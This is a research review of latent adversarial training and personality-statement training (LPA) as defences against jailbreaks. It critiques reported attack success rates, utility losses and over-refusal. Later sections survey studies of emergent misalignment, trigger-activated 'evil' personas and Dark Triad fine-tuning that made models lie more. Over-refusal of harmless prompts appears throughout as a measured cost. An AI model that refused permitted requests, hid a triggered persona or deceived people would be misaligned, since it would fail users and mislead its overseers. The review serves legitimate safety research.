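Chen and colleagues conclude that the range of behaviours matters more than the number of vectors. Their experiment shows that 512 vectors are unnecessary, but it does not test 64 similar vectors, so perhaps 64 vectors of any kind would have been enough. In a separate test, increasing the number of vectors (K) from 16 to 64 produced most of the gain in robustness. Larger sets added little and slightly increased over-refusal.

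The strength λ also needs tuning. Qwen was most robust when trained with λ = 15. Stronger perturbations produced more varied but less harmful answers, and training with them made the model slightly less robust and more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Llama and Mistral, the researchers used a λ of only 1.5.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LAT in general is limited because adding vectors explores only straight-line directions near a model's ordinary activations. Even 64 vectors cover a small part of the space. Real jailbreaks probably change activations along more complicated, curved paths that depend on the prompt, whereas target-free LAT adds the same vector to every token of every prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest adversaries that adapt to each input or combine changes nonlinearly, but have not yet tested either.

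## Latent adversarial training on personality statements

Target-free LAT needs harmful requests to train on, but not harmful answers. Latent Personality Alignment (LPA) needs neither, because it keeps the targeted adversary of Sheshadri and colleagues but replaces the requests with short statements from personality questionnaires. Researchers train the model how to answer these statements, then test whether it has also become better at refusing harmful requests.

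### From a statement to a training example

Like a targeted LAT example, an LPA example consists of a prompt, a good answer and a bad answer. For the statement "I insult people", the good answer is "I do not agree with this statement" and the bad answer is "I agree with this statement". For a desirable statement, such as "I love to help others", the answers are swapped.

Merzouk and colleagues put a system prompt before every statement, adapted from the instructions for people answering IPIP questionnaires. They tell the model to expect statements about its typical thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and ask whether it agrees with each one based on how it is now, not how it would like to be or how others see it. They add that there are no right or wrong answers and that the first instinct is usually best. The last sentence of the prompt allows the model to decline with a stock apology if answering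 would conflict with its values. That sentence is the only text in the training that resembles a refusal, and removing it made little difference to the results.

The inner adversary perturbs the prompt's activations until the model tends to agree that it insults people. The outer step then updates the weights so that the model disagrees despite the perturbation. The two answers first differ at the second word ("do" or "agree"), which almost determines the rest of the sentence. Each example therefore trains something close to a single yes-or-no decision.

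Suppose the model gives disagreement a probability of 0.9 and agreement 0.1 without a perturbation. With the losses Sheshadri and colleagues used for refusals, the defence loss is −ln 0.9 − ln(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.21. The adversary then finds a perturbation that changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, and the loss rises to −ln 0.2 − ln(1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.22. If the weight updates raise the probability of disagreement to 0.7 under the same perturbation, the loss falls to 0.71. Most of the training signal in this example comes from the adversary, because the model already gave the right answer without the perturbation.

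### Training settings

Merzouk and colleagues train a LoRA adapter of rank 64. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the adapter consists of two matrices with 4,096 × 64 entries each, or about 524,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The adapter covers four matrices in each attention block and two in each MLP.

The adversary perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, within a radius ε of 6. Each training step consists of 16 PGD steps by the adversary, followed by 4 weight updates on the same batch. The main model, Qwen3-8B, trained for 30 training steps, or only 120 weight updates.

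Merzouk and colleagues also varied which layers the adversary could perturb and the radius of the perturbation. When it could perturb only one layer, layers 8 to 16 reduced the ASR most, and the embeddings and final layers reduced it much less. Perturbing all five places together reached a given ASR in fewer steps than perturbing any single layer. A larger radius always lowered the ASR, but the gains became small above a radius of 1. The researchers therefore regard 6 as a safe choice that needs no retuning for other models. However, the ASR does not measure over-refusal, which a large radius caused in the toy case with a single refusal decision.

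The training has no benign loss, so only the adapter's size and the small number of steps limit how far the model can change.

### Two sets of 66 statements

Le and colleagues published the first version of LPA in May 2026, and Merzouk and colleagues published the second in July. Each version uses a different set of 66 statements.

| | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct |
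| Statements to agree with | 45, on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability | None |
| Statements to disagree with | 21, on sycophancy, making things up and malice | 66, on the undesirable ends of the same three Big Five traits |
| Training steps | 11 for Llama 3, 15 for Llama 2 | 30 for Qwen, 8 for Mistral |

The right answer to each May statement depends on what the statement says, but the right answer to every July statement is "I do not agree". A model could therefore fit the July data perfectly by learning to say no to everything, so testing for over-refusal is especially important for that version.

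Most of the undesirable statements in the pool that Merzouk and colleagues used describe ordinary failings, such as "I leave my belongings around" and "I often feel blue". A few come closer to describing harm to others, including "I take advantage of others" and "I get back at others". None is a request, and none mentions weapons, crime or refusal.

Le and colleagues used the self-assessment prompt for Llama 3 but other system prompts for Llama 2. They trained one Llama 2 model with the prompt from the LAT baseline, which instructs the model to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content. The prompt in that run therefore mentioned harm even though the statements did not.

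### Results on Llama 2 and Llama 3

Le and colleagues trained many models with different datasets, system prompts and numbers of steps. They excluded models that got stuck in repetitive loops on at least 2 of 100 test questions. Among the remaining models that lost at most 2% on MMLU, they chose the one with the lowest ASR and called it LPA. For a second model, LPA-overfit, they allowed a loss of up to 15%.

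The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench in per cent. CAT is the method that perturbs only the input embeddings.

| Model and training | Direct | GCG | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | 17 | 27 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 26 |
| LAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| CAT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 26 | 19 |
| LPA | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| LPA-overfit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
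| **Llama-2-7B-chat** | 3 | 40 | 7 | 17 | 15 | 21 |
| LAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CAT | 9 | 16 | 5 | 14 | 37 | 34 |
| LPA | 3 | 34 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 20 |
| LPA-overfit | 0 | 16 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 15 |

On Llama 3, LPA did nearly as well as LAT, even though its training included no harmful requests. LPA reduced the average over the six columns from 20.8% to 2.3%, and LAT reduced it to 1.3%. The two methods differed clearly only on direct requests.

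On Llama 2, LPA reduced the average attack success rate only from 17.2% to 14.3%, and GCG still succeeded 34% of the time. LPA-overfit reduced the average to 7.5%, compared with 0.2% for LAT. These figures do not support Le and colleagues' description of LPA's robustness on Llama 2 as competitive.

The next table shows utility on a 0-to-100 scale. "Clean" is a HarmBench test with harmless requests.

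| Model and training | Clean | MMLU | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | 99 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| LAT | 92 | 61.3 | 45.8 | 76.3 |
| CAT | 92 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 68.6 |
| LPA | 99 | 61.4 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| LPA-overfit | 88 | 60.7 | 66.0 | 46.7 |
| **Llama-2-7B-chat** | 78 | 46.4 | 24.4 | 63.2 |
| LAT | 13 | 43.8 | 7.7 | 18.9 |
| CAT | 67 | 45.4 | 22.4 | 55.5 |
| LPA | 79 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 61.8 |
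| LPA-overfit | 60 | 46.3 | 23.7 | 60.6 |

Le and colleagues' own scores show that LPA lowered utility by more than the 0.9% they state as the worst case. On Llama 3, the MT-Bench score fell from 79.4 to 73.4, a loss of 7.6%. MMLU fell by 2.5% of its original value and GSM8K by 2.3%. Even on Llama 2, where LPA changed the model much less, MT-Bench fell by 2.2%.

LPA's advantage over LAT on Llama 3 also depends on the test. LPA kept far more of the model's maths ability and passed more of the clean test. The two methods scored almost the same on MMLU, but LAT scored about 3 points higher on MT-Bench, which grades written answers.

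LPA-overfit shows the risk of using MMLU to decide when to stop training. On Llama 3, its MMLU score was 2.3 points below the original model's, well within the permitted loss, but its MT-Bench score fell by 41%. Assogba and colleagues found the same gap between multiple-choice scores and the quality of written answers when they reran LAT.

### Harmful requests from other collections

Le and colleagues also tested their Llama 3 model on harmful requests from outside HarmBench. The six collections they name are Do-Not-Answer, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, SEval, StrongREJECT and PoliteHarmBench. They report a "misclassification rate", apparently the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. LPA lowered the average rate from 6.9% to 2.6%. It fell from 9.9% to 4.4% on Do-Not-Answer, from 7.0% to 2.7% on HEx-PHI, from 3.3% to 1.0% on StrongREJECT and from 3.0% to zero on JailbreakBench.

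This is probably the cleanest evidence for LPA in the May experiments. Models were selected using ASR and MMLU, so the selection should have favoured these collections less than the HarmBench attacks. The improvement is also consistent, although the original model already refused most of the requests, which left limited room to improve.

Le and colleagues compare LPA with the unmodified Llama 3 and show that LPA's effect extends beyond one benchmark. They also conclude that training on personality generalises better than training on specific harmful behaviours, but the rates they give don't include a LAT-trained model. Supporting that conclusion would require running the same test on both LPA and LAT.

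### Results on Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral

Merzouk and colleagues ran their main experiment on Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over eight runs. After 30 training steps, the attack success rate was at or near zero in most of the six attack settings. Scores stayed close to the original model's on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They stopped at 30 steps because utility began to fall after that.

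Their LAT run on the same model took about 100 steps to lower the ASR for direct requests to roughly 5%. The step counts are not directly comparable because each LAT step uses different data and includes extra fine-tuning on harmless conversations.

Merzouk and colleagues reused the Qwen settings for Llama 3. LAT did better on direct requests, while the two methods had similar results on jailbreaks and utility benchmarks. This agrees with the May results, even though the July version used different training statements.

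Mistral-7B was a harder test because it has a much weaker tendency to refuse than Qwen and Llama 3. Those two models had extensive safety training, so LPA might only have reinforced an already strong tendency. The table shows the success rates of attacks on Mistral, in per cent, before and after eight steps of LPA.

| | Direct | GCG | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
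| Mistral-7B | 79 | 78 | 81 | 74 | 73 | 68 |
| With LPA | 33 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 17 |

The ASR fell by 82% on average. LPA can therefore greatly reduce successful attacks on a model that rarely refuses, but the model is still far from safe. A third of direct requests succeeded, so an attacker would do better to ask plainly than to use any of the five jailbreak methods. The near-zero rates for GCG, AutoDAN and AutoPrompt are therefore weak evidence that the model is secure.

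Merzouk and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound on what LPA can achieve, because they did not train Mistral for longer. Longer training might also do more damage. After only eight steps, the score on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, fell from 68% to 59%. The MMLU score stayed at 61%, and scores on two other benchmarks each rose by a point.

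The score on the last benchmark, Winogrande, rose from 15% to 21%. Its questions have two possible answers, so guessing should give about 50%. Scores this far below chance suggest a problem with the scoring or the answer format, so the result is not useful evidence that the model kept its utility.

### Refusals of harmless prompts

Both groups measured over-refusal on the hard subset of OR-Bench. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* by having a language model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. The hard subset contains the prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused, such as "What are some legitimate ways to protect my assets from being discovered?" A refusal rate of 66% on this subset therefore does not mean that a model refuses 66% of ordinary questions.

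On Llama 3, LPA refused 97.3% of these prompts and LAT refused 99.6%. Le and colleagues present the difference as better calibration between safety and helpfulness. But LPA answered about 27 of the 1,000 prompts and LAT about 4, so neither model is much use for questions of this kind.

Le and colleagues do not give the refusal rate for the unmodified model, but Cui and colleagues measured 69.3% for Llama-3-8B. At that rate, the original model would have answered about 307 prompts, and LPA removed more than 90% of those answers. This comparison is approximate because Cui and colleagues tested without a system prompt. In a separate experiment, they found that a system prompt asking for safe and helpful answers could greatly increase refusals of harmless requests.

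The Llama 3 results give another reason to doubt the claim about calibration. A better calibrated model would answer more harmless prompts while refusing just as many harmful ones. LPA answered slightly more harmless prompts than LAT (2.7% compared with 0.4%), but it also answered 5% of direct harmful requests, while LAT answered none. A model that refused slightly less often overall would give the same result. Cui and colleagues found this trade-off in most of the 32 models they tested. The rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89.

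The Qwen results are much more favourable to LPA. The original model refused 53% of the 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 66% for LPA and 99% for LAT. LPA and LAT had similarly low attack success rates at the points where Merzouk and colleagues compared them, so LPA's lower refusal rate is hard to explain by LPA being less safe.

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether LPA works by strengthening refusal in general. They reasoned that if it did, refusals of harmless prompts should rise in proportion to the fall in ASR. Refusals did not rise in that proportion, so the researchers conclude that general refusal cannot account for the whole effect. The proportion is only a rough guide, because a general shift towards refusal could affect harmful and harmless prompts to different degrees. The researchers also acknowledge that the 13-point increase in refusals of harmless prompts is a real drawback.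 The increase equals more than a quarter of the harmless prompts that Qwen originally answered.

It is unclear why LPA caused so much more over-refusal on Llama 3 than on Qwen, because the models, statements and numbers of steps all differed. The July experiments measured over-refusal only on Qwen, so they do not show whether the newer statements would have helped Llama 3. It is also unknown how much of Mistral's large fall in ASR came with refusals of harmless prompts.

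### The comparison with standard LAT

The two groups compared LPA and LAT under different conditions. Le and colleagues used LAT models that were almost completely robust and found that these had lost more utility than LPA. Merzouk and colleagues stopped LAT when its utility began to fall and found that it was less robust than LPA on Qwen. They acknowledge that stopping early makes LAT's attack success rates higher than in the original experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues.

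Stopping early is reasonable if a developer will not accept any loss on the chosen benchmarks. A developer willing to lose two or three points on MMLU might decide differently. In the original experiments, LAT made Llama 3 highly robust but lowered its score by 2.5 points. Comparing the full range of trade-offs for both methods would be fairer than comparing one stopping point for each.

Early stopping also failed to prevent over-refusal. When Merzouk and colleagues stopped training, the LAT-trained Qwen model had already become much less useful in a way the utility benchmarks could not detect.

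The LAT baseline on Llama 2 in the May experiments seems to have been defective. It scored 23.8 on the first turn of MT-Bench, compared with 68.7 for the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues measured a drop of only about 5 points on a single-turn version of the same test. Their LAT-trained model also answered 96% of harmless requests, whereas the one in the May experiments scored 13% on the clean test. The harmless requests came from different sources, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A problem with the training or the system prompt is more likely, so the low scores are weak evidence about LAT in general.

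The Llama 3 baseline looks more credible. Its first-turn MT-Bench score fell by about 5 points, compared with 1 point in the original experiments. Its drop on GSM8K from 75.4% to 45.8% has some independent support, since Xie and colleagues found a 15-point loss when they tested LAT on the same model. LPA's advantage in maths is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

Tuning may also have favoured LPA. Merzouk and colleagues tuned its settings on Qwen3-8B, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not use. LAT needs careful tuning, so a LAT baseline with settings from another model could perform far below its potential.

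Merzouk and colleagues say that LAT trained on harmful prompts from HarmBench, the benchmark they used for testing. If so, LAT had an advantage, which makes LPA's similar results more impressive. But Sheshadri and colleagues based their training set on examples from AdvBench, a different collection. If the July baseline used that training set, LAT also had to generalise to new requests, though its training data was much more similar to those requests than personality statements are.

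Both groups also chose which models to report using some of the measures they then reported. Le and colleagues picked the model with the lowest ASR among many candidates within an MMLU limit. The best of many noisy results tends to be partly lucky, so the chosen model's ASR is probably somewhat too low. The limit also ensured that any loss on MMLU would be small, while MT-Bench, which had no limit, fell much further. Merzouk and colleagues chose their stopping point on Qwen by watching utility, so the finding that utility was intact at step 30 partly reflects that choice.

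This objection applies less to the later experiments on Llama 3 and Mistral, because the radius and layers came from Qwen. The number of steps is an exception. Merzouk and colleagues say they did not tune it for Mistral, yet they used 8 steps there and 30 on Qwen, and they do not explain how they chose 8. With so few steps, stopping slightly earlier or later could considerably change both the ASR and the loss of utility.

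## Why training on personality statements might change refusal

None of the 66 statements is about how to respond to a request for weapon-making instructions, yet fewer attacks succeeded after training on them. Merzouk and colleagues propose that personality traits and harm avoidance share structure inside the model. The most direct evidence comes from their ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a method at a time, but other explanations fit many of the same results.

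### The shared-structure hypothesis

According to Merzouk and colleagues, a model's representations of personality overlap with the ones it uses to avoid harm. Training that keeps the personality representations stable under perturbation should also restrict the part of activation space that jailbreaks exploit.

Le and colleagues base a similar argument on simulator theory, which treats a language model as a mixture of characters, or personas. The probability of an answer is then an average over personas k, weighted by how strongly the prompt calls up each one:

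$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{answer} \mid k, \text{prompt})$$

Suppose a careful persona has a weight of 0.9 and gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, while a careless one has a weight of 0.1 and gives a harmful answer 80% of the time. The overall probability of a harmful answer is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 ≈ 0.10. A jailbreak that shifts the weights to 0.4 and 0.6 raises that probability to about 0.49. LPA is meant to keep the weight on the careful persona. A persona that rejects "I take advantage of others" would presumably also refuse to help with fraud.

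Shared structure can also be expressed in terms of the weight updates. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the loss on the statements and $g_r$ the gradient of the loss on refusing harmful requests. A small update on the statements, with learning rate η, changes the refusal loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r \rangle$$

If the gradients of the statement loss and the refusal loss are (2, 1) and (1, 1), one update on the statements with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the refusal loss by 0.03. If the gradients are at right angles, a small update on the statements has almost no effect on refusal. A positive inner product between the gradients would show that the two tasks share something, but that could be just a tendency to say no.

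### Rival explanations

Every correct answer in the July version is a disagreement, so the model may learn a habit of disagreeing that carries over to requests. Another possibility is that LPA makes the model refuse more requests of every kind.

The content of the statements may also hardly matter. Training against perturbations could make all of a model's existing behaviors harder to disrupt, including refusal. Or it could damage the model so much that it can no longer write a usable harmful answer, which HarmBench would count as a failed attack.

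The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Flipped answers | Statements unrelated to safety | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared structure | ASR rises | ASR changes little | Refusals rise less than for harmful prompts |
| Habit of disagreeing | ASR falls if most answers are "I do not agree" | ASR falls if most answers are "I do not agree" | Refusals rise |
| Stronger refusal in general | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Refusals rise along with safety |
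| Generic effect of perturbation training | ASR falls | ASR falls | No clear prediction |

### Flipped answers

In May, Le and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 with the answers swapped, so that it agreed with undesirable statements and disagreed with desirable ones. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| | GCG | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
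| Original model | 27 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 26 |
| LPA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| LPA with flipped answers | 20 | 14 | 19 | 3 | 38 |

Le and colleagues conclude that flipping the answers made the model less robust than the original against most attacks. Only the TAP result clearly supports this. Attack success rates rose by 2 points for AutoDAN and 1 point for AutoPrompt, and fell for GCG and PAIR. The average success rate over these five attacks fell slightly, from 21.6% to 18.8%.

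The comparison with ordinary LPA is much more informative, because LPA's average was 1.8%. The answers evidently mattered a great deal, which neither a purely generic effect of perturbation training nor a habit of disagreeing can explain. Most of the correct answers in the May set are agreements, so flipping them more than doubles the number of disagreements. If disagreement itself made the model safer, the flipped version should have been safer than ordinary LPA.

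In July, flipped answers seemed to have the opposite effect. Merzouk and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on several variants of the data and compared them once each had brought the ASR for direct requests down to 5% or less. The variants with flipped answers, randomly shuffled answers, statements about unrelated traits, and all 3,767 IPIP statements all reached this level, but they severely damaged the model's utility, measured with a shortened version of MMLU. The standard version, trained only on undesirable statements, scored at least 19% higher than every alternative.

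The two results may differ because of the amount of training. The flipped model from May scored 75.5 on MT-Bench, slightly above ordinary LPA's 73.4, so its training had not damaged it badly. In July, the researchers trained each variant until it reached the target, however much utility it lost. The answers used in training may therefore determine how safe a model becomes early on, while prolonged training may eventually prevent harmful answers by damaging the model. This is a guess, because the two experiments also used different models, statements and attacks.

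The damage is weak evidence about personality, because training on flipped or shuffled answers would probably harm a model even if traits and refusal were unrelated. In the earlier example, a model that gave disagreement a probability of 0.9 had a loss of about 0.21 when disagreement was correct. If agreement is correct instead, the loss is −ln 0.1 − ln(1 − 0.9) ≈ 4.6, so flipped answers require much larger changes to the weights. Shuffled answers follow no rule, so the model has to memorise them one by one.

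### Relevant and irrelevant traits

The unrelated statements covered artistic interests, intellect and sociability. Training on them reduced utility so much that Merzouk and colleagues conclude the choice of traits matters. But their results with relevant traits make this hard to establish. The model also scored far below the standard version when they trained it on both desirable and undesirable statements about conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, with the correct answers. This happened even with a mixed set of the standard size, so the number of statements was not the cause.

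The standard version differs from the unrelated one in subject matter, but apparently also in containing only undesirable statements. A fairer comparison would train the model to disagree with 66 undesirable statements about unrelated traits, such as "I do not like art". If that model became equally safe and kept its utility, the choice of traits would matter much less than the researchers believe.

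### Agreement and disagreement

Merzouk and colleagues had not expected training on disagreement with undesirable statements to work so much better than training on agreement with desirable ones. Training only on agreement also produced a low attack success rate (ASR), but it damaged the model more. They suggest that disagreement suppresses a fairly narrow direction in activation space, while agreement constrains many directions, including some the model needs for ordinary tasks. They stress that they have no direct evidence for this interpretation from the model's activations.

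The result also makes it plausible again that the model learns a habit of disagreeing, since the most successful July variant always rewards saying no. A constant answer can't be the whole reason for its success, because the agreement-only variant had one too. But a habit of saying no, unlike a habit of saying yes, could plausibly carry over to refusing harmful requests. The flipped May model is evidence against this explanation for Llama 3, but nobody has run the equivalent test on Qwen, which would involve training it to disagree with desirable statements only.

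A simple habit of disagreeing also doesn't explain over-refusal well. LPA caused far more over-refusal on Llama 3 in May, when the answers were mostly agreements, than on Qwen in July, when they were all disagreements. Such a habit would lead us to expect the opposite, although the two models differ too much for a precise comparison.

### Stronger refusal

The training prompt includes a sentence that allows the model to decline, which might have taught refusal directly. When Merzouk and colleagues retrained Qwen without that sentence, the ASR for direct requests was 4%, within the normal variation between runs, so the sentence does not explain the improvement.

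This does not rule out that training strengthened refusal in general, because "I do not agree" might activate the same internal mechanism as "I cannot comply". The best evidence against that explanation is still that over-refusal rose only modestly on Qwen. On Llama 3, refusal does seem to have strengthened in general. The researchers did not report over-refusal for the other July variants, so it is unclear whether the choice of statements affects it.

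Perturbing layers 8 to 16 had a strong effect, which Merzouk and colleagues consider consistent with their hypothesis because a model should represent abstract traits at intermediate depth. But these layers also matter for refusal. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) multiplied the activations of Llama-3.1-8B by 1.3 at one layer at a time and found that jailbreak success increased most at layer 10. Perturbing the middle layers would therefore probably affect refusal most even if personality played no role.

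### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

Merzouk and colleagues propose comparing the disagreement direction that LPA learns with a refusal direction extracted from HarmBench requests. A cosine near 1 would be evidence that LPA in effect trains refusal, but a cosine near 0 would be harder to interpret, because steering experiments have shown that nearly perpendicular directions can affect the same behaviour.

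A high cosine would not refute the shared-structure hypothesis either, because refusal is part of how a model avoids harm. Measuring harmfulness and refusal separately would be more informative, since *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that models represent them at different tokens. If LPA makes a model better at recognising harm, the harmfulness signal should rise for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. If LPA only strengthens refusal, the refusal signal should rise for both kinds of request.

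Researchers could also erase directions from a model after LPA. If the added robustness disappears when they erase a trait direction but survives when they erase an unrelated direction of the same size, the trait direction must contribute to it. They would need to check that the erasure does not also remove refusal.

Two training controls would be even simpler. One would replace the personality statements with neutral false ones, such as "I own a bicycle", and train the model to disagree with them. The other would keep the personality statements but remove the adversary. Neither group's ablations include these controls, so it is unknown how much of LPA's effect comes from the statements and how much from the perturbations.

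### Emergent misalignment

Research on harmful fine-tuning makes it more plausible that a few statements can change a model's behaviour broadly. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

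Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used sparse autoencoders to compare models' activations before and after such training. They found several features associated with misaligned personas. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would be misaligned. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, also reports that some misaligned reasoning models described themselves as having a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model with only a few hundred harmless examples.

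*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) suggests why a model might learn a general persona even when a narrow habit would fit the training data. It compared models' representations of general and narrow misalignment, and found that the general one achieved a lower training loss and was more robust to perturbations. This could be relevant to LPA, because LPA's adversary penalises any solution that a perturbation can easily undo. If the same holds for good behaviour, perturbation training might favour a broad trait over a narrow habit, but nobody has tested this.

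*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that the effects of training on character extend beyond the training prompts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to ordinary questions about health, careers or car maintenance. One set of answers expressed an "evil" character, while another gave incorrect advice with no particular character. Training on the evil character led to much stronger misalignment on other prompts than training on incorrect advice, which had almost no effect under the paper's strict definition of misalignment. That definition required clear malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. MMLU scores barely changed after the character training but fell after training on incorrect advice.

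Su and colleagues also trained models to show the bad character only when a prompt contained a trigger, using 500 examples with the trigger and 500 without. The models behaved almost normally until the trigger appeared. In another test, models were easier to jailbreak with prompts that matched their learned character, which fits the view that jailbreaks work partly by activating a persona. However, the evil training answers were themselves malicious, so their effect on harmful behaviour is much less surprising than the effect of statements about untidiness or low mood.

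### Fine-tuning on questionnaires

The closest outside parallel to LPA also uses psychological questionnaires. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on questionnaire items about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They trained "dark" versions to answer as a person with these traits would and "light" versions to give the opposite answers. The smallest training sets had only 36 items, and the training did not perturb the activations.

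The changes carried over to a different questionnaire with no items in common. On its five-point scale, the original models averaged 2.73 and the light versions 1.89, while the dark versions scored higher than the originals. The dark versions also made different moral choices. In dilemmas where causing harm was wrong on both utilitarian and duty-based grounds, the original models endorsed it 22% of the time, models trained on all three dark traits 44%, and models trained on Machiavellianism alone 54%. In a game with three opportunities to lie for personal gain, the average number of lies rose from 1.03 to 1.44.

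These results show that personality items can affect answers well beyond the training set, even without an adversary. They do not show that the light versions would resist jailbreaks, because Lulla and colleagues did not test harmful requests. The models answered every test with a number or a choice between two options, which is much more like filling in a questionnaire than writing or refusing dangerous instructions. The training data was also less innocuous than LPA's. Some items were explicit enough to violate OpenAI's usage policies, so the researchers had to discard 20 of the 64 psychopathy items for the GPT models.

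### Valence and trait adapters

The shared structure might be broader than any one of the Big Five traits. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped models' personality directions using the Big Five, the Dark Triad and traits specific to language models, such as sycophancy. They found directions for social valence, which run roughly from socially good to bad. Erasing these directions raised the rate of emergent misalignment above 40%, and strengthening them reduced it below 3%.

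The personality directions also stayed largely the same after harmful fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour, so directions extracted from a normal model could control its misaligned versions. If LPA strengthens a general preference for the socially desirable end of each trait, that would explain why consistent answers matter and why statements about artistic interests are less useful than statements about insults and grudges. It would also mean that conscientiousness and emotional stability contribute mainly because most people consider them desirable. However, Aneja and colleagues studied misalignment after fine-tuning, and their results may not apply to jailbreaks.

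Researchers have also trained separate LoRA adapters to raise or lower each Big Five trait. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests, and raising it made jailbreaks less successful. But steering a model from the same family toward conscientiousness and agreeableness, by adding a vector instead of changing the weights, made it far less safe. Training and steering toward similar traits can therefore have opposite effects on safety.

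The adapter that raised agreeableness also made the model refuse more harmless prompts, but combining it with one for conscientiousness mostly avoided this. A control adapter, trained to leave all five traits unchanged, increased the rate of unnecessary apologies almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did. Some effects that seem to come from a trait may therefore come from the training procedure.

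### Safety from disagreeable users

Cheung and Yang's results suggest that agreeableness does not make models safe. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten sets of conversations, one for each end of each Big Five dimension. The set with low agreeableness produced the fewest successful jailbreaks. They then found that conversations full of disagreeable people reduced the harm caused by fine-tuning for empathy.

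They then compared this set with three collections of empathetic conversations, using four models. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after training on two of the datasets.

| Model | Original | EmpatheticDialogues | Disagreeable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 75.0 | 36.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.7 | 88.3 | 43.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36.7 | 59.0 | 34.3 |
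| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.3 | 89.7 | 51.3 |

The low agreeableness was in the users' messages, so these results do not mean that a disagreeable assistant is safer. In a second experiment, Cheung and Yang rewrote the same conversations. Making only the assistant warmer raised jailbreak success above the original level on two of the four models. Making the users disagreeable restored much of the safety but did not reliably make the assistant warmer. When they also rewrote the assistant's replies to be warm and calming, the models became warmer and safer than the originals.

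Cheung and Yang suggest that ordinary empathetic conversations teach a model to be warm and compliant at the same time, because the users rarely pressure it. A difficult user gives the model practice in staying warm without giving in. If so, the model's response to pressure is what matters, and a model that scores high on agreeableness could either hold firm or give in. LPA's statements do not distinguish between the two. "I tolerate a lot from others", a desirable item in one of the July variants, could describe a patient person or one who cannot say no.

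The researchers' measurements of activations give this explanation little support. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the warmth and compliance directions fell from 0.846 to 0.026 after the full rewrite, but it also fell to 0.029 after ordinary warmth training. A gap that small can hardly account for the difference in safety. The safety scores are also rough, because the researchers counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as harmful.

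### Self-reports and behaviour

LPA changes how a model describes itself, so it matters whether self-descriptions and behaviour have a common cause inside the model. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested this for risk-taking in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026). They steered four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters while the models filled in questionnaires or played two games. In one game, players turn over cards for points until they stop or hit a losing card. In the other, they inflate a balloon that may burst.

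The researchers built directions from several sources and compared each with random directions of the same size. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions. Directions based on descriptions of risk-taking people or on Big Five profiles changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but behaviour in none of 40. Directions based on the model's own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 tests and had only weak, inconsistent effects on questionnaire answers. Stronger steering did not change this pattern.

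Direct instructions, such as "Take maximum risks", affected both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as the idea of choosing a larger number. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed these cues from the directions, only 32% of the behavioural effect remained.

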